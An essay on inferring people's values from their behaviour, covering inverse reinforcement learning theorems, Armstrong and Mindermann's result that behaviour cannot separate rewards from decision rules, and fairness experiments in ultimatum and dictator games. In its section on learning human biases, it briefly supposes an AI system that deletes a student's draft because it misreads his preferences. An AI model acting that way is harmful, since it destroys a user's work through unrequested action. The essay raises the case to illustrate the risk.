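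Economists often assume they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. This assumption supplies the S missing numbers. In the example, an observer who correctly assumes that moving has a reward of 0 in both places recovers the true function, while one who wrongly assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both places recovers the shaped function, which gives 9 units for every press. Both functions fit the behaviour perfectly, so an observer cannot tell from the data that the second assumption is wrong.

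Some anchors are easier to believe than others. In a study of serial-fiction readers, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. In the dictator game, a similar assumption that giving nothing has zero value would be wrong for a dictator who feels ashamed of keeping everything.

A fourth approach is to assume that rewards depend on the state alone. Observers can sometimes test this. If the person by the button cared only about where she was, she would choose to end up at B as often from A as from B. She chooses B on 71% of her turns at A and 87% of her turns at B, so the assumption is false.

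Fu and colleagues (2018) used the state-only assumption in a method called adversarial IRL, and proved that the method recovers the reward up to a constant if the outcome of every action is certain. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. According to Rawat and Rust, the robot learned to crawl when it used the recovered reward, while one trained by an imitation method failed completely.

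The assumption that reward depends on the state alone is a bigger problem for anyone who studies normative motives. If the state records only how much money each person has, such a reward can represent care for a stranger or dislike of inequality, but not act-based motives. The observer would have ruled those out before looking at any data.

### Why economists and computer scientists choose differently

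Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust connect the two fields' different assumptions to their different aims. Economists mostly want to forecast the effects of untried policies, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly want to build agents that perform well.

Economists infer preferences to predict the effects of policies that have not been tried. Denmark, for example, has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and they have varied too little over time for economists to observe the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to simulate the car market under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars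 and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Economists therefore need reward functions that remain valid outside the environment that produced the data. They tend to rely on anchor actions or formulas with only a few unknown numbers. They commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people have correct beliefs about what will follow from their actions.

A reward function that is wrong in this sense can still be useful for building an agent. Skalse and Abate prove that if people follow the Boltzmann rule, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks policies correctly in the environment where they were observed. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

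Rewards inferred from behaviour in one environment can mislead an agent in a new one. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic. If those rewards mix what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside.

Many recent IRL methods learn directly from recorded sequences instead of modelling how actions lead to new states. This saves work, but the methods still assume that people expected what in fact tended to happen.

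Occasionally researchers can assume they know the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. They treated winning a service game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0, and used the direction of serves to infer what players thought would work. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players do not serve optimally. An observer who assumed the players' beliefs were correct could have mistaken the same errors for a preference for certain serves.

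The most persuasive evidence for these models comes from experimental data held back as a test. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model using only the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

A success of this kind supports using the model to predict responses to similar changes, but it doesn't prove that the anchor was right. Suppose somebody offers the person by the button a bonus worth 1 unit to her for staying at B. The bonus adds the same amount to the true and shaped functions, so both predict the same response. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) show that important classes of predictions can be identified from behaviour even when the rewards cannot.

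### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

So far the observer has known the decision rule. Real observers have to approximate it, and Skalse and Abate ask how much error they can tolerate. Suppose an observer assumes rule f, but the person follows a different rule, g. Skalse and Abate call f robust to this error, for a given environment and discount factor γ₃, if three conditions hold. First, f can produce every policy that g can. Second, any reward function the observer could infer from a person who follows g has the same optimal policies as the true one at γ₃. Third, the same is true for a person who does follow f.

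Their theorem on discounting applies to any decision rule f_γ, with discount factor γ, whose policy never changes under potential shaping with γ. Perfect rationality, the Boltzmann rule and the maximum-entropy rule all meet this condition. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, and the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state, then for every γ₃, f_γ₁ is not robust to being assumed when the person follows f_γ₂. They prove a matching theorem for observers who are wrong about where actions lead.

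A small error in the discount factor can cause a very large error in the inferred value of a distant reward. Suppose a person is indifferent between 1 unit of reward today and a prize in 365 days. If her discount factor is 0.99 per day, the prize is worth about 39 units to her when she receives it. An observer who assumes 0.98 will conclude that it is worth about 1,594. The errors in the discount factor and the prize's value cancel as long as the prize stays a year away. But if she could have it tomorrow, an assistant relying on the observer's estimate would give up about forty times too much to get it for her.

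The damage is often smaller. Suppose the observer of the person by the button assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, but knows that moving gives no reward. He will infer rewards of 1.06 for staying at B and −0.06 for staying at A, when the true values are 1 and 0. This error doesn't change any of the best actions. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that a typical mistake is large. Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that wrong models of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them.

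Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor, although a large body of research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, as the smoker does. Evans and colleagues (2016) built an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into IRL. This removes one known error, but an observer would still have to model the rest of the person's psychology correctly.

If an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule is wrong only about β, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for no other error. If the observer only needs to find the best policies, the Boltzmann assumption still works as long as the person sometimes takes every action and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. Inference that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error in that assumption.

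Systematic weaknesses violate even the more generous condition. If quitting is best for a smoker but he smokes on most days, his most frequent action is not his best one. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will conclude that he prefers to smoke, and more data will only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

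## What behaviour reveals when the decision rule is unknown

Since assuming the wrong decision rule can be misleading, it seems natural to infer the rule from behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann asked how well this can work if nothing restricts the rule in advance. They assume an observer who knows the person's whole policy and where every action leads, so he can already predict everything she will do. He only has to split the policy into a decision rule p and a reward function R for which p(R) is that policy.

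The observer already knows her whole policy, including what she does when buttons break, onlookers leave or gifts triple. Watching her in a new environment therefore can't help here, although it did when the button broke.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy, because the decision rule could be one that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

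Being wrong about the decision rule is one way to infer the wrong reward function, though not the only one. Suppose a dictator can either split the money equally or keep it all, and she splits it. She would rather keep it all, but she has a habit of sharing. Keeping is worth 1 to her and sharing 0.5, and she shares unless keeping is better by more than 0.6. The table compares this account with four others that predict the same choice.

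| Account | Decision rule | Reward for sharing | Reward for keeping | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Share unless keeping is better by more than 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | Keeping |
| Indifferent | Share whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Greedy | Take the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Sharing |
| Anti-greedy | Take the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Keeping |
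| Habit with signs flipped | Share unless sharing is better by more than 0.6 | −0.5 | −1 | Sharing |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. We can build all three for any policy without knowing anything about the person's motives. The indifferent rule follows the policy whatever the reward, so we can set the reward to zero for everything. We pair the greedy rule with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the anti-greedy rule with the negative of that reward.

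We can also flip the signs of any pair of decision rule and reward that fits the behaviour. For a rule p, let −p be the rule that treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. If the habit account fits the dictator's behaviour, an account with exactly opposite values fits it too.

The greedy account seems to describe an ordinary generous person when it has to explain only one of her choices, but it becomes absurd when applied to her whole life, because it implies that whenever she missed a train, she wanted to miss it.

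### How badly a helper could do

A helper who has to act on one of these accounts risks a large loss. Let V^π_R be the total reward that a policy π can expect to earn under the reward function R, and V*_R the most that any policy could earn. The regret of π is the difference:

Reg(π,R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved that for every policy π a helper might follow,

max_R Reg(π,R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′,R).

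So whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. That gap is the largest possible regret. The helper's policy earns the opposite amount under −R from what it earns under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

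In the dictator's case, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A helper who flips a coin between sharing and keeping has an expected regret of at most 1. If he favours either option, his expected regret could exceed 1.

This is a worst-case result for someone with no idea which reward functions are likely. A Bayesian observer would start with some idea, but he would need one about decision rules too. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

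P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p)P(p),

and this has no value until he says how probable each rule is. Nor will data make up for a bad choice, any more than they could favour general relativity over the invisible angels. Anything that favours the habit account over its negative has to come from somewhere other than the dictator's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists regularly prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this preference does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived.

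They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If a program produces the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy, adding a short instruction to apply p to R makes it produce the policy itself. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the rewards and follow this policy" or "assign 1 to whatever this policy does". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

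How much complexity these constructions add depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these constructions, and flipping both signs, never add more than c to a pair's complexity. They prove that in any c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c of the lowest complexity any fitting pair can have, and the complexity of (−p, −R) is within c of that of (p, R).

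Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of human behaviour is written "0" and every other account takes millions of symbols. An account's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the account, but that constant can be as large as we like. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, most ordinary languages can express "take the highest" or "reverse the sign" very briefly, so choosing a special language is a weak way to favour the sensible account.

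The size of c is a more serious matter. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that c might be large, and that the number of pairs counted as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. Pairs that are close in complexity can also differ greatly in probability. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an account's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair were the simplest and the indifferent pair needed 10 more bits, the sensible pair would be favoured by about 1,000 to 1.

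So the argument also needs the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this only as an informal conjecture. They call a pair sensible if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational, and they argue that anyone who could define this exactly would nearly have solved the problem.

They give three reasons to believe the conjecture. The first is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to describe the size of every such bias correctly, whereas the greedy and indifferent pairs imply that nobody makes mistakes.

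This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, since all of these biases affect behaviour. The important quantity is the length that the pair adds to the shortest program for the policy. If brains assign values to options and then choose imperfectly among them, the shortest program for human behaviour might work the same way, in which case the sensible pair would add almost nothing to its length.

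Their second reason is better: people who see the same behaviour divide it differently into values and mistakes. Miller (1984) found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same acts. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known lottery puzzle was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If reasonable judges disagree about the same behaviour, choosing one judge's division requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

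The third reason is that philosophers and economists have tried and failed for a very long time to find a simple method of dividing behaviour into values and mistakes. But physicists also searched for a very long time before they found simple laws.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still gives no general reason to prefer a reward function to its negative. Confusing the two is the most dangerous mistake a helper could make.

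Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising long running times does not exclude the indifferent pair, which never uses the rewards. The penalty may not exclude the greedy pair either. Its rule normally has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one that earns 1, but if it can read the reward function's program, it can detect how the rewards are assigned and run the policy only once. Requiring the rule and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not an account that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

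### Is this the gap between "is" and "ought"?

When Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's point, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

The comparison fits some uses of a reward function better than others. Whether the dictator shares out of habit or generosity might be an ordinary fact about her that her behaviour alone doesn't settle, just as a car's speed doesn't settle which engine it has. Hume's gap arises when we call the habit a mistake, because we are then saying that she would do better without it. A reward function meant to guide a helper has to include such judgements, but one meant to describe her motives may not have to.

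On either reading, the observer has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the observed behaviour. The replies to Armstrong and Mindermann differ mainly in which assumption they use.

### Learning the rule where the reward is known

Sometimes we know quite well what someone wants. A chess player in a tournament wants to win, so we can treat her bad moves as mistakes and learn from them what decision rule she follows. We could then use that rule to work out what she wants in other situations.

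Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea in simulation. They worried about cases like a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead of bad planning might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system acting on that inference might then delete the draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

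The simulated people moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely they were to slip, and each type also came in a noisy version. A neural network learned the decision rule from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on that function.

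On average, the method collected 89.5% of the available reward. The same kind of network collected 79.7% if it assumed everyone followed the Boltzmann rule and 67.0% if it assumed everyone was perfectly rational.

However, the network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning method collected 98.1%, against about 87% for the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but that depends on the people being observed. The exact method, which assumes near-perfect rationality, still collected at least 96% with most of the biased but noiseless types. It collected less than 9% with people who followed the Boltzmann rule.

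They also tested a method that did not need known rewards. A network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusted its decision rule and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. This collected about 85%. Without the first step, the result was close to zero. Yet one of the versions without that step predicted behaviour best, despite having learned an almost worthless reward function, which the theorem shows is possible. After the walls of the grid had changed, it predicted a rational person's moves correctly 72% of the time, while no other method exceeded 64%.

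Both methods assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use shortcuts for particular kinds of problem. The assumption is also not enough by itself, since someone who always minimises −R plans just as consistently as someone who always maximises R. One method therefore also assumes that we know the reward in some tasks, and the other assumes that people are close to rational.

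The assumption that we know the reward in some tasks is also normative, though hardly anyone would dispute it for chess. Tasks with a reward that people agree on are much harder to find when studying normative motives. We would learn little about a habit of sharing from a decision rule inferred from chess games, because players trying to beat each other have no chance to share.

If we know a person's bias, it can even help us infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so we can't infer her preference from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

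### People who are still learning

Another approach is to assume that people make mistakes at first but improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which films she likes, and ask what an observer can infer about her tastes in the meantime.

A weaker assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner. The total reward she loses through bad choices may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices, so her average loss per choice approaches zero. This rules out the sign-flipped account of a good learner, in which she has the opposite utility function and keeps choosing the worst option, because her average loss would then not approach zero.

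If there is only one state, the observer can guess that the agent's last choice is the one she likes best. With rewards between 0 and 1, his total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the limit on her own total loss. In a sequential problem, he makes a separate guess for each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

He can't learn much else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she settles on thrillers every night, like the diner who always orders soup, no method can guarantee to learn more about her preferences than which action she ranks best.

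Their stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule, based on her current estimate of how good each option is, and that her estimates approach the truth. The observer then counts how often she has chosen each option. If p_t(a) is the share of her past choices that went to option a, his estimate of that option's reward, measured from the average over all the options, is

(1/β)(log p_t(a) − the average of log p_t over all the options).

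Her early experiments distort these shares, but less and less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's total error that depends on how fast the learner learns and is weaker if she rarely chooses some of the options. In sequential problems the method recovers differences between the values of actions, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture two further guarantees about how closely an observer can match the learner's eventual choice probabilities.

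This is progress for people whose mistakes fade. But the assumption that mistakes fade is a claim about which behaviour counts as a mistake. If a man has smoked for forty years, an observer who treats him as a no-regret learner must conclude that he wants to smoke. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the Boltzmann version doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because following that rule perfectly would require estimating the value of every action perfectly.

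### Looking inside the head

The theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's utility function when their decision rule is unknown. Two people could behave identically for different reasons, but we might discover the difference by examining how their brains reach decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe from the odds that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the reward functions in the two explanations are exact negatives of each other.

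Now suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. We can tell from the code which version we have, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. Brains have no labelled variables, and Steven Byrnes suggested in a question to Armstrong that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that turns brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases.

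June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* attempts to specify such a function. Her method searches for a decision algorithm, with its own beliefs and preferences, whose steps match the causal processes in the person's brain. The algorithm should also compress the person's behaviour as much as possible and maximise charity, a philosopher's term for interpreting people as coherent and rational where the evidence allows.

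Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks the evidence that the causal condition provides. If changing a signal in the brain changes the choice, an account in which values play no part in choosing becomes much less plausible. But the condition probably can't determine the sign of the utility function, because a signal that is strongest for the option a person picks could represent how good the option is, or how bad it is if the person always picks the worst. The principle of charity favours the first reading, and Ku's proposal uses that principle as its normative assumption.

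Interpreting the smoker too charitably could also mean treating lapses as preferences. Ku responds by giving more weight to the values people would arrive at by following their own standards for deciding what to value. In *new metaethical ai summary and q and a at uc berkeley*, she classes as distortions changes in value that those standards don't govern.

What a brain state refers to may also depend on what is outside the brain. *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that first meets a wireheaded human, one with a device that directly stimulates pleasure in the brain. It might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it had first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, although the brains are much the same.

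Ku wrote the proposal as code for a computer with unlimited power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. She says that everything except Kolmogorov complexity is computable in principle, though the computation required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Commenters compared the proposal to an unworkable but possibly useful ideal. For now, it is mainly useful for showing where the normative assumption enters.

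### How people read one another

People routinely infer each other's motives without a model of the brain, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not get from behaviour alone.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that in real life we would soon find out whether Alice wanted money or Bob from how she responds when he flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But there could also be an agent who wants Bob and still behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We never consider her because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

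He therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". We can extract the normative assumptions that people already use, such as that being drunk impairs judgement, and give them to the machine, so nobody has to derive the right ones from first principles.

A commenter objects that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences themselves, because we also have to infer how people interpret each other, and the same theorem applies there. Armstrong agrees, but doesn't think either task is impossible. He proposes looking for people's mental models of situations and the labels of "better" or "worse" they attach to them. This assumes that such labels correspond to what the person really wants. The commenter replies that we would also have to know whose labels they are. If I imagine what you want for dinner, my brain contains a model of you that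 includes your preferences, and a careless observer could mistake them for mine.

Armstrong's approach is still useful because a method of interpretation would work for many people, whereas learning one person's values tells us little about anyone else's. The method could also reproduce our errors. If everyone who knows the dictator thinks she is generous, a machine that has learned to interpret people as they do will classify her as generous too, even if more reflection would have changed their minds.

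Another commenter asks where the data for learning this method would come from. What people say about each other's mistakes is just more behaviour, like the smoker's own answers. Anyone who treats a remark such as "he only said that because he was drunk" as evidence of what the man values is making a normative assumption, though one that almost everybody accepts.

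## Experiments that separate outcomes from intentions

Behaviour can rule out a proposed utility function even when it can't identify the one a person has. For example, the claim that people's motives are purely outcome-based contains the exclusion restriction that the way a division of money came about does not enter the utility function. If the claim is true, a person offered the same divisions of money in two situations must make the same choice in both. Fehr and Schmidt note in their survey that a theory in which utility can be any function of everyone's payoffs yields very few testable predictions, but it does yield this one. A single well-designed comparison can therefore refute every outcome-based function.

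The comparison works even if people make mistakes. A noisily rational person who faces the same options with the same utilities chooses each option with the same probability, so two large groups should still behave alike. A defender of the claim would have to say that people make different mistakes in the two situations, which is hard to believe if the change does not make the decision harder.

### An offer of 2 out of 10

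In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer. But Fehr and Schmidt (1999) report in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that responders often reject low offers, in different countries and for fairly high stakes. Most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the money, and hardly any offer less than 20%.

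We can infer little about a proposer's motives from a generous offer in an ultimatum game, because the proposer may just fear rejection. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a classroom exercise, adds dictator games to separate fear from altruism. The responder's choice is easier to interpret because nobody moves after her. If she rejects an offer of 2 units, she gives up 2 units to stop the proposer from getting 8.

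Fehr and Schmidt explain these rejections by inequity aversion, a dislike of having either more or less than a fair share. They assume that people in a laboratory, who arrive as equals and get their roles at random, regard an equal split as fair. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other player's, her utility is

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and never greater than α. If β is 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a unit or gives it to the other player. If β were 1, she would be willing to throw a unit away just to reduce her lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would pay 1 unit to lower a richer player's payoff by 1.25.

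Accepting 2 units when the proposer keeps 8 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and rejecting them is worth 0, so she accepts if α is less than 1/3. The formula does not include the other offers the proposer could have made, so they cannot affect her answer.

The formula does not easily explain the dictator who gave 4 units out of 10. It applies the same penalty to each unit of inequality, so it predicts that a dictator gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt suggest penalties that rise faster as the gap grows, like the squared penalty used for that dictator, but these make the model harder to apply to more complicated games.

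Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels (2000) proposed a similar model, in which utility depends on a person's own payoff and her share of the total. For any given payoff, she likes an equal share best. The 8/2 offer gives her 2 units but only a fifth of the money. If she rejects it, both players get zero, which counts as equal shares in the model, so she may prefer to reject it.

In the model of Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002), people care about their own payoff, the lowest payoff in the group and the group's total. Accepting the 8/2 offer raises all three from zero, so this model cannot explain why anyone rejects it. Charness and Rabin therefore also proposed an extended version in which people care less about those who behave badly, but in that version people's preferences no longer depend only on outcomes.

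Exclusion restrictions can also separate one outcome-based model from another. Charness and Rabin asked people to choose between 575 each for themselves and two other players, and 600 for themselves with 900 and 300 for the other two. The chooser gets a third of the total either way, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model she should take the extra 25. But 54% chose the equal split, according to Fehr and Schmidt's survey. Those people seem to have cared about how the other two shared the rest, which the model excludes.

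### Changing only the alternative

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested the restriction that all these outcome-based models share. Proposers chose between two offers, one of which always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. Only the other offer changed between games. Each of 45 responders made a decision in all four games.

| What the proposer could have offered instead (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
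|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Of the 45 responders, 20 rejected the 8/2 offer when the proposer had passed up an equal split, but only 4 rejected it when he had passed up the chance to take everything. If only outcomes mattered, the four percentages would be the same apart from chance. A responder with an α of 0.2 would accept 8/2 every time, and one with an α of 0.5 would reject it every time. A different α or a more complicated penalty for inequality would not fix the models, because the payoffs from accepting 8/2 are the same in every game, and so are the payoffs from rejecting it.

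When the only alternative was 2/8, the proposer could avoid being far ahead only by falling equally far behind, and more responders accepted his offer. When he had no real choice, his offer could not show good or bad intentions, but 8 responders still rejected it. They may have disliked the inequality itself, although a few may have been confused or spiteful.

Defending the outcome-based theory by redescribing the outcomes, as with the polite guest's last apple, means giving up the claim that only the division of money matters. Under the new description, receiving 2 units from a man who could have given 5 is a different outcome from receiving 2 units from a man who had no choice.

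The experiment also doesn't show whether the responders resented what the proposer was trying to do, or concluded that he was a greedy person and therefore cared less about him. In David Levine's model (1998), a player puts more weight on another's payoff if she thinks he is altruistic, and can put a negative weight on it if she thinks he is spiteful. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005) built a general model of this kind. In one of their examples, the responder rejects an 80/20 split if the proposer could have chosen 50/50, but accepts it if he had no choice.

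An experimenter could separate the two explanations by rolling dice to set the offer and telling the responder how much the proposer had given in an earlier dictator game. If she rejected offers that favoured the proposer more often when he had given little in the earlier game, his intentions in the present game could not be the reason, because he did not choose the offer.

### Letting dice decide

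Falk and colleagues tested for intentions by varying what the proposer could choose. Sally Blount (1995) instead compared ultimatum offers made by people with offers made by a random device, which took the choice away from the proposer altogether. On average, responders demanded about $3 out of $10 when a proposer who stood to gain from a low offer made it, and little more than $1 when the device made the offer.

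Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, praise Blount for making low offers equally likely in both conditions, because a responder might otherwise be angry about a device that usually treated her badly. But they point out two problems. First, people in the human condition decided as both proposer and responder before knowing which role would count, so they had to think about the proposer's position, while those who faced the device did not. Second, in one treatment the experimenters made the offers but led responders to believe they came from real proposers, and some responders may have noticed the deception.

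Their own experiment, published in 2008, avoided both problems. The 112 participants were students in Zurich, none of them in economics. They played once, in pairs, and each player started with 12 points worth one Swiss franc apiece. The first mover could take up to 6 points from the second mover or give her up to 6, and the experimenters tripled anything he gave. She could then reward him by giving him points, or punish him by spending up to 6 of her own, with each point she spent costing him 3. She had to state her response to each of his 13 possible moves before she learned which one he had made.

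In one condition, with 33 pairs, the first mover chose his own move. In the other, with 23 pairs, an experimenter determined the first mover's move by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of the second mover. The experimenters matched the odds of each move to how often first movers had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and showed these odds to the second movers in both conditions. The table gives the average effect of the second mover's response on the first mover's payoff.

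| First mover's action | He chose it | Dice chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Neither takes nor gives | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Gives 4 | 4.58 | 1.65 |
| Gives 6 | 6.55 | 1.39 |

A first mover who takes 6 points ends up with 18 and leaves the second mover with 6. Second movers punished this move more than five times as hard when the first mover chose it as when dice determined it. Across all moves, each extra point in the second mover's favour raised her response by about 1.2 points when the first mover chose and by about 0.3 when the dice determined the move. No second mover behaved completely selfishly when the first mover chose, but 30% did when the dice determined the move, and the median response to every roll was to do nothing.

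These results are hard to reconcile with any purely outcome-based model. They are also evidence against the view that people respond only to intentions, because that view predicts no response to dice. This evidence is weaker, as the slope of 0.3 is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The 8 responders who rejected an offer that the proposer could not avoid are further evidence against it. Nicklisch and Wolff also interpret such experiments as showing that both inequity and intentions matter, with one or the other seeming to dominate in different situations.

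Individual responses suggest how concerns about outcomes and intentions might work together. If the first mover takes 6, the second mover can equalise their payoffs only by spending her 6 remaining points on punishment, which leaves both with nothing. If he gives 6, she can equalise their payoffs by handing back 12. For each move, second movers can be ranked from the harshest punishment or most generous reward downwards. When first movers chose their own moves, the second mover a quarter of the way down this ranking equalised the payoffs exactly for all 12 moves that took or gave something. When dice decided, this was true for only one of the 12. Perhaps people choose how much to reward or punish by aiming for equal payoffs, but often need somebody to thank or blame before they do either. The experiment was not designed to test this.

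Several earlier experiments had found little or no sign that people reward kind intentions. Falk and colleagues suspect that the first movers in some of them had too narrow a choice, because they could be more or less kind but couldn't hurt anyone. In others, returning a favour greatly increased the total payoff, so people might have done it for that reason, whatever the first mover intended. Both explanations are plausible, but Falk and colleagues changed several features of the design at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which change mattered.

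Brain imaging provides some indirect support. James Rilling and colleagues (2002) found more activity in the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, when people cooperated successfully with a human than when they earned the same money by cooperating with a computer. According to Fehr and Schmidt's survey, the players in this study met repeatedly, which makes the result hard to interpret, but a later study with a simplified game found the same difference. Even so, activity in a brain region is only weak evidence of what someone values about cooperating with a person.

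### Utility functions with beliefs in them

If intentions matter, a utility function has to include beliefs, because a responder can't judge whether an offer was kind without some idea of what the proposer expected. In ordinary game theory, utility depends only on the players' actions and their results. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989) developed psychological game theory, in which utility can also depend on the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

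Rabin (1993) used this theory to build the first precise model of reciprocity. He measured how kind a player is by comparing what she gives the other player with the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given him, leaving out options that are worse for both. Dividing the difference by the whole range gives her kindness, k. If k′ is how kind she believes he is being to her, and x is her own payoff, then her utility is

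U = x + k′(1 + k).

When k′ is positive, being kind in return raises her utility. When it is negative, she gains by being unkind.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player can give the other only a higher or a lower payoff, so a player's kindness is either ½ or −½. Suppose one player believes that the other will cooperate and expects her to cooperate too. Then k′ is ½, and the kindness term adds ¾ to her utility if she cooperates and ¼ if she defects, so she cooperates as long as defecting would earn her less than half a unit more.

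If each instead expects the other to defect, k′ is −½ and both defect. The same two people, with the same utility functions, can therefore treat each other well or badly, and their expectations are correct either way. Fehr and Schmidt point out in their survey that this makes the pair's behaviour difficult to predict.

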